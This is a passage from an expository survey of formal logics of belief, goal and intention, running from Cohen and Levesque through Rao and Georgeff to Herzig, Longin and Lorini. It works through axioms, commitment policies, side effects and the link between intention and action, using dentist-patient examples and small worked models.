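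The formal definition does not capture this plausible idea. Creel and colleagues define an outcome as a set of whole histories, so whether a history belongs to the set does not depend on the time. Suppose the patient has just rinsed and now wants to rinse with outcome s. She has to believe that she has not just rinsed with outcome s. Since she knows that she has just rinsed, she must believe that the actual history is not in s. She must also believe that it will not be in s after the next rinse, and by strong realism she cannot choose a future in which it is. She therefore still can't intend to rinse again. If outcomes are instead sets of history-time pairs, the outcome of a clean mouth can be false after the first rinse and true after the second.

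To address the example of Kohl on Everest, Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents do not put things off forever. If an agent has a persistent goal and does not come to believe it impossible before she drops it, then at some time she strongly intends it. Singh could then no longer just wait, because at some point he would have to believe that he was about to do something that would put Kohl on the summit. But the theorem still holds, and the new assumption does not make Singh's plan the reason Kohl gets there. The plan might fail, and Kohl might climb the mountain years later on his own initiative. To rule that out, the logic would need a way to express that an agent's action brought about the result.

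## 1991–1998: Rao and Georgeff make goal and intention primitive

Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, whether a patient intends something on Monday can depend on what she reads on Wednesday, because an intention is partly a persistent goal. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by making intention primitive. They give belief, goal and intention one accessibility relation each, so on Monday the patient has a set of belief worlds, a set of goal worlds and a set of intention worlds. BEL φ, GOAL φ and INTEND φ hold if φ is true in every world of the corresponding set. Axioms then relate the three attitudes, and separate axioms describe how long an agent keeps an intention. A patient who intends on Monday to see the dentist and loses interest on Wednesday still had the intention on Monday, but she isn't an agent who keeps her intentions.

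A drawback of this method is that the logician now has to add an axiom for nearly every property that Bratman ascribes to intention, and check that the axioms are plausible and consistent with one another.

### Worlds as trees of options

In Cohen and Levesque's models, each world is a single history. If the patient might go to the clinic or stay at home, there is a history for each, just as there would be if she didn't know whether it would rain. The models do not distinguish the choices open to her from facts she doesn't know.

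Rao and Georgeff make each world a tree, with one past and a branching future. The branches within a tree are the agent's options, and she has several belief trees when she doesn't know what the world is like. If the patient is unsure whether the clinic is open, for example, she has two belief trees. Both have a branch on which she walks to the clinic and one on which she stays at home, but the walk leads to a filling in only one of the trees.

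Two new operators describe the branches. "Optional ψ" is true at a point in a tree if ψ is true along at least one path that starts there, and "inevitable ψ" is true if ψ is true along all of them. F and G now apply along a path. If the clinic is open, "optional F (the tooth has a filling)" is true because the patient can go, but "inevitable F (the tooth has a filling)" is false because she can stay at home.

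Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, show how to obtain such trees from decision theory. A decision tree has decision nodes, where the agent chooses, and chance nodes, where the outcome is outside the agent's control. They replace the chance nodes with a separate tree for each outcome, so that every tree contains only decisions. Their example is Phil, a member of the House of Representatives, who can stand for his House seat again, run for the Senate or retire, and can commission an opinion poll before he decides. He has four belief trees, one for each combination of a favourable or unfavourable poll with a won or lost Senate race.

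Phil knows that he could retire but doesn't consider it seriously, so retirement is a branch in his belief trees but not in his goal trees. The paths in his goal trees have a value of 200 for keeping the House seat, which he is sure to win, 300 for winning a Senate seat and 100 for losing the Senate race. If he maximises expected value, he should run for the Senate when he thinks his chance of winning is above one half. His intention trees contain only the best branches, so each step from belief to goal to intention removes some of his options.

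### Why goals about options imply beliefs

One tree is a sub-world of another if it results from cutting branches off the other and changing nothing else. Rao and Georgeff impose two conditions:

- For every belief world, at least one goal world is a sub-world of it.
- For every goal world, at least one intention world is a sub-world of it.

Rao and Georgeff call the first condition strong realism. We can call the two conditions together the sub-world condition, to keep the name "strong realism" for Cohen and Levesque's condition. The sub-world condition makes GOAL φ → BEL φ valid when φ is a statement about options, that is, when "inevitable" has no positive occurrence in φ outside the scope of an attitude operator.

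To see why, suppose the patient has the goal that a filling be an option. Each of her belief trees has a goal tree as a sub-world, and that goal tree has a path that leads to a filling. Since cutting branches never adds a path, the belief tree has the same path. The filling is therefore an option in every belief tree, so she believes it is an option. The same argument shows that INTEND φ implies GOAL φ.

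The argument fails for "inevitable". If the patient's goal trees omit the branch on which she stays at home, a filling may be inevitable in all of them but not in her belief trees. This is the right result, since a person who has settled on something may still think she has an alternative.

The principle also covers sentences about the present. Sub-worlds agree on present facts, so the patient can have the goal that her tooth is sound now only if she believes that it is sound now. Anything she still wants to bring about must be in the scope of F.

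GOAL φ → BEL φ can hold together with Cohen and Levesque's Bel_i φ → Choice_i φ, which looks like its reverse, because the two principles apply to different sentences. If both held for every sentence, an agent's goals and beliefs would coincide. In their work on deliberation, Rao and Georgeff also require every goal world to be a sub-world of some belief world. Whatever the patient believes inevitable is then also inevitable in her goal trees, because cutting branches off a tree cannot create an exception, and so it becomes one of her goals. GOAL φ → BEL φ applies to her goals about what is optional, which must also be beliefs.

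Meyer and colleagues trace the contrast to two views of time. For Cohen and Levesque, the actual course of events is a single line, and the agent considers several lines because she doesn't know which one is actual. For Rao and Georgeff, time branches. A patient might choose to go to the clinic when she could stay at home. For Cohen and Levesque, staying at home is then a history compatible with her beliefs that she hasn't chosen. For Rao and Georgeff, it is a branch in her belief trees that she has removed from her goal trees.

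In the second picture, however, no branch is marked as the one that will actually happen. The patient can believe that her visit is optional or that it is inevitable, but the operators cannot express the ordinary belief that she will go although she could stay.

### A filling without the pain

The sub-world condition lets an agent have goal worlds that do not come from any belief world. Rao and Georgeff use these extra worlds to solve the side-effect problem. In the following model, the patient has one belief tree, and each of her two goal trees is also an intention tree:

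| Tree | If she goes to the clinic | If she stays at home | Which worlds it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | filling and pain | neither | belief |
| g₁ | filling and pain | branch cut off | goal and intention |
| g₂ | filling and no pain | branch cut off | goal and intention |

The model satisfies the sub-world condition because g₁ is b with a branch cut off, and each goal tree is a sub-world of itself. In b, every path with a filling also has pain, so the patient believes it inevitable that a filling always hurts. She intends the filling because it is inevitable in both g₁ and g₂, but she does not intend the pain because it does not occur in g₂.

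Cohen and Levesque needed her belief about the drill to change at some point, but in Rao and Georgeff's logic g₂ blocks the inference even if she is certain for the rest of her life that fillings hurt. Similarly, she can believe that the sun will inevitably rise without having the sunrise as a goal, as long as there is at least one goal world in which it doesn't rise.

The world g₂ doesn't make her a dreamer either. She would have the goal that a painless filling be an option only if every goal tree had a path to one, and g₁ has none. Her attitude to the pain is therefore neutral. But she still considers g₂ impossible, and it is hard to say in what sense she has committed herself to trying to realise it. It is best seen as a technical way to record that she isn't committed to the pain.

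The solution works only without the extra requirement from the work on deliberation, that every goal world be a sub-world of a belief world. That requirement rules out g₂, so the patient again has the pain as a goal whenever she has the filling as one. In that work, Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their conditions are very strong and refer to their other papers for weaker ones.

Another difficulty is that the axioms permit g₂ but do not require it. If we delete it from the model, the patient has the same beliefs but now intends the pain. The logic does not explain why she should have a goal world where the filling is painless but not one where she gets the filling without leaving home. If we added the latter, she would intend the filling without intending to go to the clinic, even if she believed that going was the only way to get it. Side effects and necessary means are formally alike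 here, as they were for persistent goals.

An agent in this logic does, however, intend everything that follows by logic alone from what she intends. If the patient intends to have a filling and a crown, she intends to have a filling, because every world in which she has both is one in which she has a filling. She also intends to have a filling or lose all her teeth, along with everything else that follows logically from having a filling. Rao and Georgeff admit that their logic has this problem, known as logical omniscience. They mention a weaker semantics by the logician Brian Chellas that would partly relieve it, but they keep the usual one.

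### The asymmetry thesis

Bratman holds that an agent's intentions must be consistent with her beliefs, so it is irrational for her to intend something while believing that she will not do it. But she need not believe that she will succeed. A patient who has heard that her tooth may be too decayed to fill can reasonably intend to have it filled while doubting that it can be filled.

In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) compare the existing systems. They conclude that Cohen and Levesque's system captures some aspects of the asymmetry thesis but leaves some side-effect problems unsolved. Their own system, they find, solves all of those problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis.

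Under Cohen and Levesque's strong realism, the patient with the doubtful tooth can't choose a filling she believes she won't get, because she must believe that every history she chooses is possible. She can choose a filling she isn't sure she'll get, by choosing only the histories in which the treatment works. But those histories also contain the pain, so she chooses that too.

Under the sub-world condition, a patient who intends that a filling be inevitable must believe that it is an option. Every tree has at least one path, so a filling that is inevitable in all her intention trees is also optional in all of them, and the principles for statements about options carry this over to her goals and then to her beliefs. She therefore can't intend a filling that she considers impossible. She can intend one without believing it inevitable, but she has to be certain that the option exists. If the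 tooth is beyond repair in one of her belief trees, that tree has no path to a filling. Some goal tree must be a sub-world of it, so that goal tree has no path to a filling either. The patient then can't even have the filling as a goal, although the thesis was supposed to allow this case.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, meet both demands by requiring only that every two of the three sets of worlds overlap. For single histories, this is the weak realism described earlier. An agent may intend what she doubts and need not intend the side effects she foresees, but she can't intend anything she believes will not happen. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi later used possibility theory, a theory of graded uncertainty, to build a framework that meets the same requirement for beliefs and goals.

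Literal overlap is too strong a condition for trees. If the patient intends that a filling be inevitable, it would have to be inevitable in any shared tree, so she could not be certain that she has the option of staying at home. Rao and Georgeff give a weaker gloss, that an agent who desires something doesn't believe its negation to be inevitable. This holds if at least one desire tree is a sub-world of at least one belief tree.

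Pairwise overlap also permits a conflict among all three attitudes. Suppose the patient intends to see the dentist on Thursday, has the goal of spending Thursday at her desk, and believes that she can't do both. A history in which she sees the dentist and misses work belongs to her belief and intention sets. One in which she works and misses the dentist belongs to her belief and goal sets. One in which she does both belongs to her intention and goal sets, but not to her belief set. Each pair of sets shares a history, but if her belief is true, she can't both carry out her intention and reach her goal. To exclude the conflict, a single history would have to belong to all three sets.

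By 1995 Rao and Georgeff were describing twelve systems for different kinds of agent instead of looking for one correct system. They built the twelve by combining two ways the sets can be related, by which worlds they share and by which trees are sub-worlds of others.

### Three kinds of commitment

The conditions so far relate the patient's attitudes at one moment. How long she should keep an intention is partly a practical question, which Rao and Georgeff discuss using the example of OASIS, an air-traffic management system then being tested at Sydney airport. Such a system assigns landing times, and the wind may change while it calculates them. Recalculating everything at each change wastes time it needs for issuing directives, but if it never recalculates, it may follow a schedule that no longer works.

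For an agent who intends that φ inevitably come true, Rao and Georgeff distinguish three policies:

| Commitment | She keeps the intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | BEL φ |
| Single-minded | BEL φ, or she no longer believes optional F φ |
| Open-minded | BEL φ, or optional F φ is no longer a goal |

"Until" is weak here, so an agent may keep the intention forever. Suppose the dentist tells the patient that her tooth has to come out. A single-minded patient drops her intention to have it filled as soon as she believes him. A blindly committed patient keeps the intention, and since intending a filling implies believing that it is an option, she can't believe him. This fits Rao and Georgeff's later description of blind commitment as refusing any change in belief or desire that conflicts with the agent's commitments.

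Open-minded commitment lets an agent drop an intention when its goals change. Joe, who intended to go to Mars until he thought about the training, may give up the intention once the trip is no longer one of his goals. The policy still rules out some changes. If a patient would be content with either a filling or a crown and intends a filling, she may not switch to the crown while the filling remains an option in all her goal worlds. But no axiom restricts when goals may change, so an agent who drops a goal whenever it becomes inconvenient also counts as open-minded. Singh's dilemma between stubborn agents and agents who constantly reconsider therefore recurs for goals. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed policy, open-minded about ends and single-minded about means.

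Branching time makes McDermott's puzzle about Little Nell easier to handle. Dudley believes he can rescue her, so her safety is an option in all his belief trees. It isn't inevitable, because those trees also have branches on which he does nothing. None of the three policies lets him drop the intention merely because he believes it can succeed. Under single-minded commitment, he keeps the intention because he believes this.

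Rao and Georgeff also assume that every intention ends at some time: INTEND φ → inevitable F ¬INTEND φ. Without a restriction on φ, this contradicts the rest of their logic. "The clinic is open or it is not" is true in all worlds at all times, so every agent always intends it. They mention that one could, if necessary, limit the axiom to sentences about actions, because an agent may want to maintain some state, such as healthy teeth, for good. The limit would also remove the contradiction, provided that trivial sentences such as "I will go or I will not" don't count as sentences about actions.

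From the axiom without this limit, they prove that a blindly committed agent inevitably comes to believe that she has achieved what she intends, because her intention ends on every path and can end only when she has that belief. The proof applies the axiom only to that intention, so it does not depend on the contradiction. If her beliefs are also always true, she inevitably achieves what she intends. The proof is valid, but it also covers a patient who is blindly committed to having a tooth filled when no dentist can fill it. The axioms imply that she will one day falsely believe that the tooth has a filling. If we add that her beliefs are always true, the axioms imply that there is no such patient. As with Singh's example of Kohl on Everest, the conclusion follows without any mention of what the agent does.

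Rao and Georgeff themselves note that the result is the same whether or not the agent acts intentionally, and that the corresponding results for single-minded and open-minded agents rest on conditions that an agent can't enforce. They therefore also prove that a single-minded agent does come to believe she has succeeded if she intends some basic action at every moment and keeps her beliefs about what she can still achieve after each action. But she keeps those beliefs only in what Rao and Georgeff call "a world free of surprises", which rules out events like a power cut at the clinic.

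The 1991 logic came without a proof of completeness, which would show that its axioms yield every sentence true in all its models. In *Decision procedures for BDI logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1998) complain that most formal theories of such agents lack a sound and complete set of axioms, which makes it unclear how the theories could help anyone build an agent. In response, they offer a family of logics of belief, desire and intention.

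### Doing what one intends

A final axiom connects intention with action: INTEND(does e) → does e, where e is a basic action, one that the agent can perform in a single step. "Does e" means that on every branch the agent performs e next, successfully or not, so the axiom guarantees only that the agent attempts e. Rao and Georgeff insist that failing differs from not trying. A thief who bungles a bank robbery, for example, leaves the world in a different state from one who stays at home.

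Meyer and colleagues find the axiom too strict, because an agent might reasonably postpone what she intends. For most intentions, the axiom already allows postponement. A patient who decides on Monday to see the dentist on Thursday intends that she inevitably go at some time, so the axiom does not apply to her intention. It applies when she is in the chair and intends to open her mouth as her very next step. If she then decides to wait a minute, a defender of the axiom can say that she no longer intends to open it now.

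But this reply doesn't answer every version of the objection. The patient may fully intend to open her mouth now, then lose her nerve at the last instant and not even try. The axiom rules this out, so it describes an agent who never suffers from weakness of will. That may be a reasonable specification for a designer, but it isn't true of people.

A different problem arises when an agent has not yet settled on one of several possible actions, because she has no intention for the axiom to apply to. Rao and Georgeff propose either treating deliberation as an action she can choose or letting her pick arbitrarily among the actions she intends.

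The definition of "does" also conflicts with the idea that the branches of a tree are the agent's options. If the patient intends to open her mouth now, the axiom implies that she does so on every branch of the actual world, so keeping it shut is no longer an option. She may still believe, falsely, that she could keep it shut. If her beliefs are always true, she can't believe that she has any alternative to what she is about to do. A logic with separate operators for possible and actual action can avoid this result, because it allows the patient to be about to open her mouth while keeping it shut remains possible. Meyer and colleagues say that Lorini and Herzig's work on attempts requires both operators.

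## 2004: a goal becomes the choice of a future belief

Rao and Georgeff secured the persistence of intentions by adding axioms about commitment. In 2004 Herzig and Longin went back to Cohen and Levesque's method of defining goals in terms of belief and choice, but they changed both halves of the definition of an achievement goal:

- Cohen and Levesque: AGoal_i φ = Choice_i F φ ∧ Bel_i ¬φ
- Herzig and Longin: AGoal_i φ = Choice_i F Bel_i φ ∧ ¬Bel_i φ

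Under the 2004 definition, a patient has the achievement goal of having a filling if she doesn't yet believe she has one but comes to believe it in every future she has chosen.

According to Meyer and colleagues, the reason for the first change is that an agent is meant to give up an intention at some stage, and she can give it up as achieved only if she believes she has achieved it. Whether the tooth has a filling doesn't affect when she stops. If the dentist fills it under sedation and nobody tells her, she will keep looking for a dentist. The same reason supports the second change. The patient should keep the goal until she believes she has the filling, whether she is sure she has none or has just woken from sedation and doesn't know.

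The second change also lets an agent who is unsure whether something is true have both it and its opposite as goals. Suppose the patient is unsure whether her name is on the clinic's waiting list. She wants to learn that it is on the list and, after her treatment, that it is off again. The old definition doesn't let her have both goals, because the first requires her to believe that her name is off the list and the second that it is on. The new definition allows both while she is unsure. Herzig and Lorini want this result because an agent can intend a state and its opposite for different times.

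### The general who will never know

Herzig and Longin illustrate the first change with a variant of the Byzantine generals, a puzzle about commanders who communicate through unreliable messengers. General i sends general j a message. Let r be "j has received the message". When the messenger leaves, i believes that r is false and that he will never find out whether it has become true, perhaps because nobody can get back through the enemy lines. He can still choose futures in which the messenger always gets through. Choice_i F r and Bel_i ¬r then both hold, so r is an achievement goal under the old definition, even though i believes he will never know that he has achieved it.

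Under the new definition, r is not a goal of General i. He believes that he will never believe r (G ¬Bel_i r), which is equivalent to ¬F Bel_i r. Under strong or weak realism, an agent can't choose what he believes to be false, so Choice_i F Bel_i r fails. In the original puzzle, a messenger might come back with an acknowledgement, so General i could choose futures in which he learns that the message arrived, and r could be his goal.

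Meyer and colleagues write the general's second belief as Bel_i G(¬Bel_i r ∧ ¬Bel_i ¬r), that he will never believe either r or its negation. But G covers the present, when he believes ¬r. By positive introspection he believes that he believes ¬r, so the two assumptions contradict each other. The argument needs only Bel_i G ¬Bel_i r, which is consistent with the rest of the story.

It is less clear that the general has no such goal. He sent the message because he wanted j to have it, and his ignorance of the outcome doesn't change that. Similarly, a patient who registers as an organ donor wants her kidneys to save someone after her death, but she is certain that she will never believe that they have, so under the new definition this can't be her goal. A defender can answer that the definition describes goals an agent has to manage. Registering can be the donor's goal, because her task ends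 when she believes that she has registered. Her wish for what happens afterwards can still be expressed as Choice_i F φ, but it doesn't count as a goal.

Herzig and Lorini give a purely logical example of the same problem. A nervous patient might want the needle to be in her gum without her believing that it is, which has the form φ ∧ ¬Bel_i φ. Cohen and Levesque's definition allows this as an achievement goal, yet she can never believe that she has achieved it. She would have to believe both that the needle is in and that she doesn't believe it, which introspection and consistency exclude. The new definition therefore rules the goal out. The loss is small, because she can still aim at the past-tense version. After the injection, she can consistently believe that the needle went in without her noticing.

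### Wanting a filling and wanting to believe in one

The new definition makes AGoal_i φ equivalent to AGoal_i Bel_i φ. The proof uses only the logic of belief. If the patient believes φ, then by axiom 4 she believes that she believes it. Conversely, if she does not believe φ, then by axiom 5 she believes that she doesn't, and by axiom D she cannot also believe that she does. Bel_i φ and Bel_i Bel_i φ are therefore equivalent. Replacing Bel_i φ with Bel_i Bel_i φ in both halves of the definition turns AGoal_i φ into AGoal_i Bel_i φ.

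The two changes also turn out to be one. Applied to the sentence Bel_i φ, Cohen and Levesque's definition gives

Choice_i F Bel_i φ ∧ Bel_i ¬Bel_i φ.

By the same axioms, the second half is equivalent to ¬Bel_i φ, which gives the new definition. Herzig and Lorini therefore describe the new achievement goal as an "epistemized" version of the old one, with a belief as its object.

Under the old definition, an agent could have the goal of believing something without having the goal that it be true. For example, a patient waking from sedation may want to hear that the dentist has finished. She has the goal of believing that her tooth is filled, but not the goal of having it filled, because she doesn't believe that the filling is missing. The new definition gives her both goals. This seems right if she would go back to the chair on learning that the dentist hadn't finished, but not if she only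 wants reassurance.

One advantage of this definition is that agents know their own achievement goals. The patient knows what she chooses and what she does not believe, so she believes that she has a given achievement goal exactly when she has it. This was not true of Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals.

### How goals persist without a clause for persistence

In their abstract, Herzig and Longin announce conditions under which achievement goals persist. Herzig and Lorini present a short proof that uses an operator for events. Let a be any event, such as a phone call, a power cut or one of the patient's own actions. The formula [a] φ means that if a is about to happen, φ will be true just after it, so [a] ⊥ means that a is not about to happen. Unlike After, this operator concerns only what actually happens next.

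The proof rests on an axiom called "no forgetting":

Choice_i [a] φ ∧ ¬Choice_i [a] ⊥ → [a] Choice_i φ.

Suppose the patient has chosen at least one future in which the clinic phones next, and in every such future she goes there on Thursday. Then if the clinic phones, she still chooses to go on Thursday. In terms of worlds, every world she chooses after the call results from the call happening in a world she had chosen before it.

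Now let φ be "the tooth has a filling", and suppose the patient has φ as an achievement goal.

1. In every chosen future she believes φ at some time, either now or later. If it is later and a happens next, the belief is still to come just after a, or has just arrived. So Choice_i(Bel_i φ ∨ [a] F Bel_i φ).
2. She does not believe φ now. By negative introspection she believes that she doesn't, and by strong realism she chooses that she doesn't. This removes the first alternative and leaves Choice_i [a] F Bel_i φ.
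3. If a happens next in at least one chosen future, "no forgetting" applies, with F Bel_i φ in the place of φ. The result is [a] Choice_i F Bel_i φ.
4. After a she either believes φ or does not. If she does not, she satisfies both halves of the definition and still has the goal.

Together the steps prove

AGoal_i φ ∧ ¬Choice_i [a] ⊥ → [a](Bel_i φ ∨ AGoal_i φ).

The patient keeps the goal through every such event until she believes that she has the filling. The first three steps also work for Cohen and Levesque's achievement goal, with φ in place of Bel_i φ. The last step fails because that goal lapses when an event such as sedation leaves her unsure. The second change prevents this lapse.

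The condition on a is always met for the patient's own actions, because Herzig and Lorini assume that an agent who is about to do something does it in all her chosen futures. Her own actions therefore can't surprise her. This axiom treats a patient who knocks over a tray of instruments as having chosen to do so. Herzig and Lorini also describe a variant in which the axiom covers only what an agent tries to do.

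Step 3 of the proof fails if the event happens next in none of the chosen futures, that is, if Choice_i [a] ⊥ holds. Suppose the power fails on Thursday morning. If the patient was certain that it wouldn't, she has to revise both her beliefs and her choices. If she thought that it might but chose only futures in which it didn't, she has to revise only her choices. "No forgetting" doesn't determine what she chooses next in either case. She may look for another appointment or give up on the filling, whereas under Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal she would have to keep trying as long as she thought she could still get the filling. If she had also chosen a future in which the power fails and she returns a week later, the proof would apply and she would keep the goal.

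Surprise replaces Cohen and Levesque's unspecified exit condition χ. The student who plans to climb the dormitory wall has not chosen any future in which someone opens the door first, so he is free to drop the plan if someone does. But an irrelevant surprise, such as a dog barking across the street, has the same formal effect. To distinguish the two events, the logic needs an account of how choices change after a surprise. In *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017) still counted the revision of intentions among the important issues that few formal approaches had addressed.

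Under "no forgetting", an agent can't lose interest in what she has chosen unless a surprise, an event she had not chosen, changes her mind. A patient who wants a filling, for example, can't simply go off the idea on Wednesday. The definition of a goal no longer includes persistence, but only because the logic requires everything an agent chooses to persist in this way.

Because achievement goals now persist, Herzig and Lorini can define intention without a separate concept of persistent goal. An agent intends φ if φ is one of her achievement goals and she believes that the other agents, including nature, will not bring it about without her. The patient who finishes breakfast before dawn therefore no longer intends the sunrise. The pain of the drill still meets the condition about other agents, since she won't feel it unless she goes to the clinic.

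### Goals that a false belief can meet

The new definition replaces the choice that φ will be true with the choice that the agent will believe φ, and Meyer and colleagues call it stronger than the old one in this respect. But beliefs can be false, so the second choice does not in general imply the first. A small model shows this, though neither Meyer and colleagues nor Herzig and Lorini point it out when they present the definition.

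Suppose the patient doesn't know whether her dentist is honest. An honest dentist will fill the tooth. A dishonest one will only polish it and show her someone else's X-ray, and she will be convinced either way. The model has four worlds, with h for the honest dentist and c for the cheat:

| World | Next world | Does the tooth have a filling? | Worlds compatible with her beliefs | Chosen worlds |
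|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀, before the visit | h₁ | no | h₀, c₀ | h₀, c₀ |
| c₀, before the visit | c₁ | no | h₀, c₀ | h₀, c₀ |
| h₁, after the visit | h₁ | yes | h₁ | h₁ |
| c₁, after the visit | c₁ | no | h₁ | h₁ |

The model satisfies KD45 for belief, strong realism and "no forgetting". Before the visit, the patient doesn't believe that she has a filling, and she comes to believe it in both chosen futures, so a filling is her achievement goal. But in the future that starts at c₀, the tooth never gets a filling, so Choice_i F Bel_i φ is true and Choice_i F φ is false. If c₀ is the actual world, everything she has chosen comes about even though her tooth remains unfilled.

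Cohen and Levesque's agent may also stop trying because she wrongly thinks she has succeeded, but she has then made an ordinary mistake and fails to get what she chose. Here the false belief is enough to give her what she chose. She could have left c₀ out of her chosen worlds, and a patient who cares about her tooth presumably would, but the definition doesn't require it.

A further axiom in Herzig and Lorini, "no learning", removes the gap under strong realism:

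[a] Bel_i φ ∧ ¬[a] ⊥ → Bel_i [a] φ.

Under the "no learning" axiom, if an event is about to happen and will leave the agent believing φ, she must already believe that φ will be true if the event happens. The patient in the model violates this axiom because the visit convinces her that she has a filling, although beforehand she thought it might leave her without one. If the axiom held, she would leave the clinic still in doubt, and c₁ would be compatible with her beliefs.

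The general argument starts from the Euclidean condition on belief, which implies that every world the agent considers possible is compatible with the beliefs she has in that world, so those beliefs are true there. "No learning" preserves this from one moment to the next, because any outcome of an event that her earlier beliefs allowed remains compatible with her later beliefs. Her beliefs therefore stay true along every history she considers possible. By strong realism, all her chosen futures are among these histories. If she comes to believe φ in every chosen future, φ is therefore true in every one, and Choice_i F Bel_i φ implies Choice_i F φ.

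Under weak realism, the argument covers only the chosen futures that the agent considers possible, so she could still choose one that she considers impossible and in which she is deceived. A cruder axiom, competence, also rules out that case. Creel calls an agent competent about φ if she is always right when she believes φ. If Bel_i φ → φ holds in every world, a future belief in φ guarantees φ whatever the agent chooses, but she can then never be wrong about φ. "No learning" is less drastic because it still allows false beliefs. A patient who is certain from the start that a dishonest dentist is honest can still go home deceived, even though she gets a real filling in every future she chose.

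Herzig and Lorini also list a principle of realism, ¬(AGoal_i φ ∧ Bel_i G ¬φ), under which nobody has a goal that she believes will never be true. They list it before introducing "no learning", but the axioms stated by then don't imply it. They allow a patient to be sure that her tooth will never have a filling, and also sure that a hypnotist will convince her that it has one. If she chooses this future, a filling is her achievement goal. Adding "no learning" rules out this case, by the argument about true beliefs.

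Under the "no learning" axiom, Herzig and Lorini assume that when an event happens, the agent learns that it has happened and nothing more about its outcome. The logic therefore can't treat looking in the mirror to check for a filling as one event with two possible results, and it needs separate events for seeing a filling and for seeing none. The axiom also implies that someone who thinks an event might fool her must expect to remain in doubt after it. But a real patient may know that a good enough liar would convince her and leave her in no doubt.

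### Why the second half matters

The short definition of a goal, Choice_i F Bel_i φ, keeps only the first half of the new achievement goal. Bonnefon and Longin also use it in *Relation of Trust and Social Emotions*. Under this definition, every tautology is a goal of every agent. For example, because Bel is normal, a patient believes in every world that the tooth has a filling or it does not. F covers the present, so in every world she believes this now or later. Choice is also normal, so she chooses that she will believe it, which makes it her goal.

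Under strong realism, all her beliefs become goals. If she believes that she has a cavity, she believes that she believes it, and therefore chooses that she believes it. Since the present counts as part of the future, the cavity is one of her goals. Bonnefon and Longin don't impose strong realism, so their agents have the tautologies as goals but not necessarily everything else they believe.

Restoring ¬Bel_i φ removes both results, because an agent can no longer have an achievement goal that she already believes is true. As with Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals, she can also have a conjunction as an achievement goal without having each conjunct as one. Herzig and Lorini show why this must be so for intentions. Any sentence φ is equivalent to "φ and ⊤", so if intending a conjunction always meant intending each conjunct, everyone who intended anything would also intend the tautology ⊤.

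There is still a reason to let an agent have φ as a goal while already believing φ. In an example from Bonnefon and Longin, a driver on a one-way street has the goal that his car not be damaged, and he trusts other drivers not to come from the wrong direction. He presumably believes that his car is undamaged, so this can't be an achievement goal. Choice_i F Bel_i φ doesn't express what he wants either, because it holds if he believes at the present moment of every chosen future that the car is undamaged, even if another car hits it a minute later in all of them.

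Herzig and Lorini instead define the intention to maintain φ as Bel_i φ ∧ Intend_i G φ. This covers the later collision. But because their intentions include achievement goals, the driver must, in every chosen future, come to believe that nothing will ever damage his car again. Once he believes that, he no longer has the goal. Treating a goal as something to be given up suits getting a filling better than keeping a car undamaged.

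## 2008–2010: intention as the choice of an action, and its use in logics of trust

Under the 2004 definition, a patient keeps a goal until she believes she has reached it. An intention to act can be simpler, because it can refer to the action itself without mentioning her later beliefs. The formula is Choice_i F Does_{i:α} ⊤ for acting at some time and Choice_i Does_{i:α} ⊤ for acting now.

These formulas omit most of Cohen and Levesque's definition of an intended action, which removes two of its problems. A patient who has just rinsed her mouth can intend to rinse again, because she no longer has to believe that she hasn't just rinsed. She can also intend both to get through her appointment and to phone her sister during it, since both only need to happen in every chosen future, in any order. The omission also means that the formulas alone do not connect an intention with anything the agent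 does. Longin and Nguyen add this connection with two axioms for the present-tense form.

### From choosing to doing

The two axioms are:

- Choice_i Does_{i:α} ⊤ ∧ Capable_i α → Does_{i:α} ⊤
- Does_{i:α} ⊤ → Choice_i Does_{i:α} ⊤

If an agent chooses to do α now and is capable of it, the agent is about to do α, and an agent who is about to do α has chosen to do it. Since doing α also implies being capable of it, the axioms together imply that an agent does α if and only if the agent chooses to do α and is capable of it.

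The first axiom resembles Rao and Georgeff's rule for basic actions, but their "does" includes failed attempts. Here, doing an action means performing it successfully, so the axiom has to include capability. A patient whose jaw has locked can choose to open her mouth and fail. But if nothing prevents her from opening it, the axiom rules out her choosing to do so and then losing her nerve at the last instant.

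The axiom is stronger than it looks because capability requires only one possible execution of the action. Suppose two patients phone the clinic at the same moment for the last free appointment. Either could get it, so each is capable of booking it. If each chooses only futures in which she books it, the axiom implies that both do. Since only one can, the logic rules out both patients intending to book the appointment when each is capable of it. The axiom is reasonable for actions like opening one's mouth, where choosing to act is normally enough if nothing is in the way, but not for actions whose success depends on what someone else does.

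### Accidents, mistakes and habits

Longin and Nguyen say of the second axiom that doing is "by definition intentional". Suppose the patient leaves the clinic with another patient's umbrella, mistaking it for her own. If taking another patient's umbrella is an action in the logic, she must have chosen it. By weak realism, she then can't believe that she isn't about to take another patient's umbrella. But she does believe this, so the logic makes her mistake impossible.

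A defender can answer that we have misdescribed the action. The patient intentionally takes the black umbrella by the door, which happens to belong to someone else. Bonnefon and Longin build this answer into their language by reserving the word "action" for events that an agent intentionally causes. The second axiom then becomes a rule about which events may have an action symbol, so accidents are not counterexamples to it.

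The rule has consequences for Longin and Nguyen, however, because their logic also contains prohibitions on actions. If "taking another patient's umbrella" is a forbidden action, nobody can violate that prohibition by mistake. To cover mistakes, one would have to forbid the result of someone leaving with an umbrella that isn't hers.

Habits are harder to redescribe. Suppose the patient taps her foot in the waiting room without noticing. By the second axiom she has chosen to tap it, and by introspection she believes that she has. If she also believes that she is capable of tapping it, the first axiom implies that she believes she is about to tap it. She therefore can't tap her foot without noticing, and we can't redescribe the tapping as something she has noticed she is doing. One could treat it as an event that happens to her, like a hiccup, but she can stop tapping as soon as someone points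 it out, and she can't stop a hiccup that way.

### Trying without succeeding

Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi (2006), in *Introducing Attempt in a modal logic of intentional action*, had already proposed a looser link between intention and action. They take trying as the basic notion and define doing as trying under the right conditions. Let Tries_{i:α} φ mean that i is about to try to do α and that φ will be true afterwards, and let Pre(α) be the conditions under which trying to do α succeeds. Then:

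- Tries_{i:α} ⊤ ↔ Choice_i Tries_{i:α} ⊤
- Does_{i:α} φ = Tries_{i:α} φ ∧ Pre(α)

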